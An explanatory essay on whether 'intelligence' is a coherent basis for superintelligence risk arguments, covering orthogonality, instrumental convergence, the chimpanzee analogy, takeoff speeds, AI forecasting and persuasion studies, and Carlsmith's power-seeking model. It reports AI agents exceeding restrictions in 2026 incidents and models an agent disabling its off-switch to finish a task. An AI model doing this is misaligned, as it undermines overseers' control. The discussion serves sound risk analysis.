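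A machine with many competing goals might change in the same way, and Müller and Cannon are right that the paperclip example makes this easy to miss. But such a change wouldn't always be an improvement. One of their online critics imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Neither has to switch sides or give up nationalism, because they started with different loyalties, not mistakes in reasoning.

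Häggström thinks reflection would make every superintelligence good only if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if it were true, it might not save us. If only pleasure mattered morally, for example, a superintelligence might replace us with something that gets more pleasure out of the same atoms.

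Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Of these specialists, 41% favoured internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate, and 45% opposed it. Realists are also less likely than others to be internalists. Dung argues that internalism wouldn't help in any case. Internalists say that people who talk expertly about right and wrong without caring aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which would change how we describe the machine but not what it does.

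A more promising objection concerns how machines learn. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, superintelligence and decent values would usually develop together, even though either could in principle exist without the other. As support, Railton cites the reasoning problems of psychopaths. Dung mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis, but this is weak evidence, since many of Germany's leading scientists were Jewish and had lost their posts.

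The limited evidence from AI points the other way. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward, and the system learns to get more of it. Dung notes that developers can train a system to excel at almost any target, including silly ones. Some video-game systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. But nobody knows whether developers could produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence by rewarding an arbitrary target.

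Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Without values, Heylighen says, a machine couldn't tell which of the countless facts about a situation are relevant. A machine does need some way to tell what is relevant, but this need not come from good values. A burglar can tell which facts are relevant to a burglary. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and greed, which a model could absorb too.

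So nobody has shown that a generally intelligent machine must have good goals, and the repaired argument still holds as a claim about what could happen. How likely bad goals are depends on the training, and we can't work out that likelihood from the orthogonality thesis.

### Does Bostrom's book use the word consistently?

A related criticism is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "intelligence" inconsistently, and that no single meaning would make all its conclusions plausible. The book does use the word in three ways.

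| Part of the book | What "intelligence" means | What Bostrom uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | Performance in virtually all domains of interest | Saying which machines the book is about |
| Equation for the intelligence explosion | A quantity that grows | Estimating how fast AI might improve |
| Orthogonality thesis | Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Asking whether ability limits goals |

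The critics' best example is the equation that calculates how fast a system's "intelligence" grows by dividing the effort spent on improving the system by how hard it is to improve. The equation treats intelligence as a single quantity, which Ernest Davis also objected to.

Their example about "superpowers" is weaker. Bostrom lists six areas in which a superintelligence could excel, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. The critics object that skill at planning wouldn't by itself give a machine all six, but Bostrom doesn't derive them from planning. In his account, a full superintelligence has them because it outperforms us in virtually every domain, and a machine that is good only at improving AI might develop the others.

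Bostrom says that he is using a narrower sense of intelligence in the orthogonality thesis. Authors may define a word differently for different purposes if they don't carry a conclusion from one sense to the other without support. Here the support has to come from the premise that a machine with all our abilities could still have almost any goal. The critics find this premise not credible, because those abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires. But some people in history with great literary and philosophical gifts had appalling desires.

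In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but admits that "intelligence" has too many connotations, and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead. Using one of these terms from the start would have prevented much of the dispute with Müller and Cannon.

### From solving problems to having drives

Another possible switch is from being able to solve problems to having drives, such as the urge to survive. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that we expect the two to go together because evolution produced every intelligent creature we know. An animal that doesn't try to stay alive leaves few descendants, so every animal's intelligence developed to serve survival and reproduction.

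Developers select AI systems differently, by adjusting the numbers inside a model so that it does better at tasks like predicting text or following instructions. Training doesn't reward a model for lasting longer. Drexler compares this to breeding dogs and cattle, which people selected for usefulness rather than survival in the wild. He thinks that, by default, this produces a system that applies its intelligence when someone asks it to. This is one reason he has long favoured building AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent.

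Drexler treats orthogonality as reassuring because, if intelligence and goals are independent, a system could be extremely intelligent and have no lasting goals of its own. But he acknowledges that language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and can imitate those people. Developers could also build systems with persistent goals, deliberately or under commercial pressure.

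In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the word "goal" causes confusion because it covers both the deep drives of living things and the narrow targets of a program. *Computers Don't Want* (2025) similarly questions whether Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Bostrom doesn't make this switch, though anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a creature that craves life and power does. He warns against attributing human motives to machines and says that an AI need not value its own survival at all. He argues that survival would be useful to it anyway, because an agent can do more towards its goals for the future if it still exists then. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources and keeping its goals unchanged. Bostrom notes that most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because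 not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

Drexler replies that this holds only for systems that act on final goals, and that many writers forget this condition. Soares had already offered an answer in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises, so a system that completes them must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behavioural sense, which implies nothing about feelings. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

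In the comments on that essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that "want" is now ambiguous. A system may find ways round every obstacle to the goal in its prompt, then do the same for a different goal when the prompt changes. He pointed out that arguments about AI risk rely on wants that we can't control so easily.

An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off during a task even if it has no lifelong goal. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but a 5% chance of being switched off first. Its chance of finishing is then 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, and disabling the switch would raise this to 90%. If its only goal is to finish, it should disable the switch, but if it also values obeying its operators more than the extra 4.5 percentage points, it should leave the switch alone.

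Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this kind of trade-off. He argues that although power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI might also care about such things, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. Its answer was no, with good moral reasons.

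That answer shows moral understanding, which defenders of orthogonality never denied a machine could have. How an agent acts when a rule prevents it from finishing a task is better evidence. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded their restrictions while pursuing assigned tasks. These incidents show that a system can treat a rule as an obstacle without any evolved drive, but they do not show that it has lasting goals of its own or would seek power after the task ended.

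## Does human dominance over chimpanzees show what a superintelligence could do?

A machine that sought power would threaten humanity only if it could get enough of it. The best-known reason for thinking that a superintelligence could is our own position relative to chimpanzees. They are stronger than we are, but people decide whether they have forests to live in, and the explanation presumably has something to do with our brains. The argument goes like this:

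1. A fairly modest difference in brains gave people control over what happens to chimpanzees.
2. Machines could exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, or by more.
3. So machines could gain control over what happens to us.

This argument starts from something that has already happened, unlike most arguments about superintelligence. But it works only if we have some way to compare our lead over chimpanzees with a machine's lead over us, and if machines could turn their lead into control as we did.

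### A name for something unexplained

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the argument without defining intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that 77 people and no chimpanzees have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the past thirty years. They think something about human brains explains this, and they call it "intelligence", whatever it turns out to be. They compare it to fire, which people made long before they understood combustion and which can burn someone who knows no chemistry.

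This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger can't be real until someone defines it. It helps less with prediction, because things with similar effects can work in different ways. The Sun's heat comes from nuclear fusion, but for thousands of years people thought of the Sun as a fire. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated that a Sun made of burning coal would go out after about 5,000 years, but the Sun has shone for more than four billion. Similarly, a machine that proves theorems may lack whatever put us so far ahead of chimpanzees, or it may have something that takes it further.

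### Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes how far ahead of us a machine could be. It draws intelligence as a line that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee to the "village idiot", with Einstein right beside him, and then continues far to the right. In everyday life we put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the line. But their brains have the same parts, and both differ much more from a chimpanzee's than from each other. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be much further to the right.

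If ordinary people and Einstein are as close together as the diagram shows, AI that took decades to reach the village idiot could pass Einstein soon afterwards. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises the case for the diagram: on any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or performance on various tasks, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial.

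But different measures put the gaps in different places. A chimpanzee's brain is about a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, while ours is only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. If we measure control over the planet instead, mice and chimpanzees are close together and we are far ahead of both. If we count discoveries in physics, the average person and the chimpanzee are both at zero, and Einstein is far to the right, as Hofstadter wanted.

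Yudkowsky's diagram compares brains by their distance "in the space of brain designs", not by what their owners can do. The chimpanzee argument depends on this distinction, because a modest change in brains is supposed to have produced an enormous change in power. If that can happen between species, a small difference between two human brains might also matter a great deal.

The history of AI gives the diagram mixed support. Chess programs could play like amateurs by the late 1960s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about thirty years to cross the human range. In mathematics, language models crossed most of the human range in less than four years, between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2026, when they solved famous open problems.

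Yudkowsky's main point doesn't require a unit of intelligence, though. We have no reason to think the best human brains are near the limit of what is possible. Evolution shaped them for hunting and for arguing over how to share food, and most of us struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

### Brains and culture

A human brain isn't enough on its own to win a Nobel Prize. People had brains much like ours for many thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry, but they lacked the knowledge that later generations would discover and pass on.

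Growing up in human culture isn't enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. Gua did better than Donald on many early tests but never learned to speak. Donald was copying Gua's noises by the time the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people succeed mainly by learning from each other, often without knowing why a technique works. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and lived on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate regularly. The explorers left out some of the steps that the Yandruwandha used to make it safe, and they wasted away despite eating plenty of it. Nobody thinks the explorers were less intelligent than the Yandruwandha,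 who had inherited a better way to prepare the fern.

If Henrich is right, the crucial difference between our brains and a chimpanzee's may be a talent for learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about objects and six were about other individuals. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds.

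| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All tasks about objects** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Finding a reward after it changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All tasks about other individuals** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copying a solution that someone demonstrates | 86 | 10 | 7 |
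| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks with objects but about twice as well on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills help us acquire our other skills. They suggest that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

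They also mention another explanation. The children did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so our distinctive talent may be working out hidden causes, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour. That talent would be closer to general intelligence. The ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers with most of their mental development ahead of them.

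A bigger problem is that other animals later matched the apes on these tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, so did ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. Either these abilities don't require much brain, or the tasks are too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. If the tasks are too crude, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the object tasks is weak evidence that general intelligence didn't matter. The copying result is harder to explain this way, since children scored 86% and chimpanzees 10%.

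Other species also show how little we can infer from the human case alone. A chimpanzee's brain is more than twice the size of a baboon's, but chimpanzees don't control what happens to baboons, which are far more common. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out. Many pairs of species differ in mental ability, but one species almost never decides the other's future. Our relationship with chimpanzees shows that a difference in minds can lead to a huge difference in power, but we can't learn from it how often that happens or how large the difference would be between us and a machine.

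### Why human progress was so sudden

Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the split between them, which is fast by evolutionary standards. Some people expect AI to make a similar leap. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for a more gradual rise. One of his reasons is that evolution didn't mainly select chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it wouldn't be surprising if a few simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at all of these (quoted by Ngo in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). But AI developers select for useful abilities from the start, so they should find such changes earlier and progress should be smoother.

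In the discussion of Ngo's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. After years of physics, the student learns algebra very quickly, and anyone who measured only algebra would see a sudden leap. A student who had aimed to learn algebra from the start would have improved more steadily.

Ngo doubts both halves of Christiano's argument. He gives a 50% chance that evolution could easily have produced culture earlier by selecting for it, and only 30% that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Culture may have arrived suddenly because it isn't much use until a species can copy well. Suppose each person passes a skill on to one other, and p is the chance that the copy is good enough to pass on again. Then:

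average number of people who ever have the skill = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill from the person before, the skill lasts for 10 people on average, counting its inventor. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. If each learner also invents one new skill, learners will eventually know about 10 skills each at 90% and about 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in copying therefore gives them ten times as many skills, without anyone becoming more inventive.

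One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. People can learn to catch a fish long before they can learn to build a house, so the number of skills a group can pass on might grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument isn't conclusive, but thought copying matters even more when skills build on each other.

Whoever is right about the speed, even a gradual rise in ability could leave us far behind, and Christiano doesn't argue that machines will stay close to us. Ngo notes that the gradual rise Christiano expects is still much faster than any mainstream forecast. A slower rise mainly gives people more time to notice problems and respond.

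### Machines that start with our culture

A slightly cleverer chimpanzee can't learn chemistry from other chimpanzees, because none of them knows any, whereas a language model is trained on much of what people have written about it. If humans came to dominate chimpanzees because they began accumulating knowledge, machines can't gain the same advantage over us, because we already have that knowledge and they get it from us. A machine that thinks somewhat better than a person and starts with the same knowledge seems closer to a very gifted colleague than to a human among chimpanzees.

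In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope uses this difference to argue against forecasts of a sudden leap. Pope thinks human progress took off because people began to pass on what they learned, most of which had previously been lost when they died. AI training already keeps what a model learns, so it has no comparable waste to eliminate.

Human culture is still a slow way to pass on knowledge. A chemist spends some twenty years in education before discovering anything, and can pass on only part of what they know. Copying a trained model takes minutes and leaves nothing out, so p in the formula above is 100%. At present, however, what a model learns on the job mostly survives only in notes. If developers solve that problem, a million copies could each learn something different and share all of it the next day. People have never been able to do this, so machines might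 gain a large lead over us in accumulating knowledge even if no single machine were a better thinker.

They would also have to learn what we never wrote down. The Yandruwandha recipe for nardoo was no use to the explorers until someone showed them all the steps, and much of the knowledge used in factories and hospitals exists only in the habits of their staff.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the chimpanzee argument focuses on intelligence when what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Human power, they say, comes from technology. Modern people differ very little biologically from people who lived before farming, but we can alter the planet's climate and they couldn't. In that sense, they say, we are already "superintelligent" compared with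 our ancestors.

Comparing ourselves with our ancestors is useful because their brains were roughly the same as ours but their technology was different. They could have learned to use the technology we invented, whereas chimpanzees couldn't run a power station even if we gave them one. Technology therefore explains our advantage over our ancestors, but not our advantage over chimpanzees. Machines can also use technology and increasingly help to design it, so it won't necessarily remain an advantage for us.

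Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In the path to disaster they describe, AI first gains capability that gives it power, and that power then lets it escape our control. They think people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the first step, and so put all their effort into giving powerful machines good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable machines from becoming powerful. Their methods include giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and building in automatic shut-offs like the circuit breakers that stop trading when markets crash.

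People can design an AI system, choose what it has access to and test it before release, whereas chimpanzees could do none of this with humans. This is the most important difference between their position and ours, and it makes the analogy look too pessimistic, provided people use these options.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't be more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI" in any useful sense. This is almost true by definition, since every improvement in AI also improves the team. The important question is whether the people contribute anything to the team. In chess, strong players working with computers beat computers playing alone for several years, but today a person can hardly do better than to play the program's recommended moves. The team is then as strong as the program, and the person has only nominal control.

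Narayanan and Kapoor think the chess example is unusual because chess rewards fast calculation and few jobs do. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes chess, where computing power limits people, from writing, where the limits are in the task itself, and from medical research, where nobody yet has the necessary knowledge. Extra intelligence might help much less with writing and medical research than it did with chess.

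### Forecasting

Their argument leads to two testable predictions. They expect AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that people are already close to that limit.

For forecasting, the limit is easy to calculate. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster says q, then:

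expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Suppose an event has a 30% probability and a good human forecaster says 40%. The expected score is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would improve on it by only 0.01.

But the true probability depends on what the forecaster can find out. A coin toss is much more predictable for someone with a high-speed camera than for someone watching from across the room. Today's five-day weather forecasts are about as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. The weather is as chaotic as ever, but meteorologists have better measurements and models. We can't tell how close people are to the limit of what can be predicted just because they often get things wrong.

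AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The same institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

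Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters rarely updated their answers and worked mostly alone, although they normally work in teams, which do better. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human data age.

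Some of the AI systems may also have copied the current betting price, which they could see on market questions. On those questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on the leaderboard with a rule that repeats the price. By 11 August the leaderboard had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the rule and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the typical superforecaster came closest.

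Live contests avoid the problem of old human scores. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports on a spring tournament of about fifty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which people took the first two places and an AI system came third. An AI system won a separate contest on financial questions. Alexander estimated that the best AI would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the site's top professionals, but thought the overall evidence was too close to call. *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends live contests over tests on past events, in which information about the outcome can leak into the AI's answers.

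So by the summer of 2026 AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, and no evidence showed it was far ahead. This fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the view that AI will keep improving past the human level. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, calls forecasting "a great test case" and expects a decisive answer within two years. If scores level off near the best human results, that will be good evidence for a limit, at least in forecasting.

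### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion have found a clearer lead for AI, but over ordinary people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Most of these debates asked people only to change their opinion, which required no sacrifice.

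Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded against their own interest. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into particular answers, some right and some wrong. Claude succeeded about 68% of the time and the human persuaders about 60%, even though the humans were paid for succeeding. When Claude argued for wrong answers, people answered fewer questions correctly and earned less.

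Neither experiment used trained persuaders, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right. The stakes were also low. In an earlier Google test that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion. But the quiz also shows why self-interest may offer less protection than they suggest. The people who lost money thought they were acting in their own interest, because Claude had misled them about which answer would pay. Successful swindlers mislead people in a similar way, and their victims usually think they are getting a bargain.

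### Speed, numbers and access

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both predictions, and AI never becomes much better than the best people at forecasting or persuasion, it could still do far more of each. A human swindler can work on only a few victims at a time. An AI that was no better, and fooled only one person in a thousand, would have ten thousand victims after ten million conversations.

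Forecasting already works this way. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered in five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The head of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. An AI can do this without better judgement than the best human forecasters, because it can search hundreds of markets a week for prices that are slightly wrong.

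The company's head didn't expect to repeat the feat, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. The AI made money quickly, but other people's responses then limited how much more it could earn. A machine trying to gain political or military power would also meet opposition, some of it from other machines.

In other fields, people were far from the limit. Predicting the shape of a protein doesn't depend on quick reactions, and biologists worked on the problem for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold made most of it routine in 2020. Chance doesn't limit a better thinker in mathematics, and AI has now settled questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Scientific research probably includes problems of both kinds, so AI could be far ahead of us in designing materials but only slightly ahead in predicting elections.

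The case for keeping control therefore depends less on limits to AI's capability than on whether people will restrict what it is allowed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was more cautious than its rival Cruise and did better, while Cruise lost its licence and shut down. They admit that having a person approve every decision doesn't work well, because it either slows everything down or leads the person to approve without looking. They prefer automatic limits and occasional checks.

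Cruise's failures were easy to see, and they hurt the company. Commercial pressure to avoid mistakes is weaker when they are hard to notice or harm someone else, and a company in a race may accept more of them to move faster. AI agents have already worked around restrictions at companies that were trying to enforce them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to let machines act without waiting for a person.

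## Can the arguments be restated without the word "intelligence"?

Companies and governments can restrict dangerous machines only if they can tell which machines are dangerous. The description "too intelligent" isn't specific enough for an engineer to test or a judge to rule on, so several people who worry about superintelligence have tried to describe the danger in other words.

### Banning the word

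The philosopher William James described some people arguing about a man and a squirrel. The man walks round a tree, while the squirrel moves so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? Everyone agrees about who moved where, so they disagree only about the words "go round". Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test for such arguments, which he calls the method of elimination:

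1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably about the word.

Without the word "murderer", people who disagree about O. J. Simpson still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, but people who disagree about Pluto may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet". Chalmers allows that banning a word can also leave people unable to state a real disagreement, as banning "good" would if it were a language's only moral word. He thinks this happens in English only with very basic concepts. "Intelligence" doesn't seem to be one of them, because we can describe what intelligent people do without using the word.

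Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, and Bostrom wrote a book about machines that would be smarter than humans. Their dispute isn't only about wording, because even without the phrase they could disagree about whether an AI system will ever be able to break into most of the world's computer networks and stay hidden while engineers search for it.

A shared word can also hide a disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay *Taboo Your Words* recommends a similar test, imagines a group of futurists who all expect "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years and congratulate each other on agreeing. He thinks they might find they expected quite different things if they had to describe what they expected to see. He also warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one.

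### What "outwit" turns into

Take the sentence "a superintelligence would outwit us". "Outwit" has to go as well, since it means to defeat someone by being cleverer. One restatement is that the machine would usually get its way against people who were trying to stop it, because it could:

- predict their responses better than they could predict its next move
- find weaknesses in computer systems, laws and plans before anyone fixed them
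- mislead people about what it was doing while they were watching it
- keep a plan going for months and repair it when something went wrong
- learn from its own mistakes during the conflict.

We can look for evidence on each of these separately, and so far the evidence is mixed. AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters and is very good at hacking, but it still learns on the job mostly by keeping notes.

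The restatement also makes us say who "us" is. A machine that could fool a small company might not fool a national intelligence agency.

Replacing the word with a list of abilities does lose something, because the list might leave out the ability that matters most. A list written in 1900 would not have included hacking. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play, and "outwit" covers any moves that work. This is a good reason not to treat any list as complete. But the beginner is confident because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times, and no machine has a record of winning conflicts with humanity.

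### Replacing the word with abilities

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. The speed form is easy to restate without the word "intelligence". At a million times human speed, a mind would do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day. The collective form is also easy to restate, since we can count minds and compare what groups achieve.

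Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as "vastly qualitatively smarter" than a human mind, which uses "smarter," a word the restatement has to avoid. He illustrates differences in quality with animals, which lack complex language and would not gain it by thinking faster or working in larger groups. This example shows how human minds differ in quality from animal minds, but not how a superintelligence would differ from human minds.

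The same book lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. These are much easier to test. For example, evaluators can record which networks a machine breaks into. A machine might be excellent at hacking but very bad at social manipulation. The list doesn't settle how much better than people the machine must be, or whether having one superpower would lead to the others.

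The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further and restates the whole argument, in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
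- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power.

A system can have some of these without the others. For example, AlphaGo plans its moves but has no information about power, while a language model that only answers history questions may contain a lot of information about power without planning to gain any.

Carlsmith then gave a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

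| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
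| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are guesses, but the steps help critics say exactly where they disagree. Drexler could question the incentives to build planning agents, since he favours separate services. Narayanan and Kapoor could question the step from damage to disempowerment, since they expect people to limit what machines can access.

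None of the steps requires ranking minds, so someone who rejects the single-scale view can still accept the argument. The main question Carlsmith leaves open is which tasks belong in the "set". This matters because a machine that led only in engineering would be a very different opponent from one that also led in persuasion.

### Replacing the word with effects

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, later suggested economic growth of 20% to 30% a year as a rough benchmark for such a transition, about ten times the usual rate. At 30% a year the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

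Karnofsky's definition handles uneven abilities well. It allows for AI that changes the world while lacking many human abilities, so AI could meet it without being able to count eggs, and several systems could share the work. The definition is useful to someone planning for large changes of any kind.

A definition based on whether AI has caused an industrial revolution is less useful as a warning. Nobody can test a model for that in a laboratory. Growth also depends on laws, investment and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, so a very capable system might have little effect for years. And the definition doesn't distinguish a transition that people control from one they don't. A machine that seized power quickly might do so before the growth figures changed.

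### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction, which is working out what you will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They describe a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering where it is possible to do much better than humans do.

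Separating prediction from steering makes the orthogonality thesis easier to understand. A doctor and a poisoner may predict equally well what a drug will do to a patient, but they steer towards different outcomes. Likewise, two machines that predicted perfectly would agree about the facts but could still pursue different goals.

Prediction and steering can both be measured in particular cases. The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts, and we can measure steering by how often a system reaches an outcome from different starting points and against different opponents. But there are countless things to predict and outcomes to steer towards. If one machine is better at predicting weather and another at predicting elections, we again have to choose how much weight to give each. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by claiming superiority at "almost every kind" of prediction and steering,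 which doesn't require an overall score.

"Steering" does no harm as a replacement for "intelligence" as long as we can ban it too, though it might seem to be the sort of replacement word that *Taboo Your Words* warns against. For example, "the machine steers towards having more computers" becomes "the machine takes actions that get it more computers, and tries others when those fail", which an investigator can check in the machine's records.

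### Many tools instead of one mind

All these definitions can apply to a single machine, and most of us picture one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed thinking instead about comprehensive AI services, which are systems that each perform a limited task, including the task of developing new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could do, but only the whole collection would have that range of abilities. A company designing a drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan the trial. None of them would need to have the goal of getting the drug to market.

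Drexler's proposal replaces a vague question about AI's nature with practical questions about who assigns each task, when the service stops, and what it passes on to the next one. It doesn't address whether customers would accept this arrangement. They might not, because one agent that does the whole job is often more convenient than a dozen services that someone has to coordinate.

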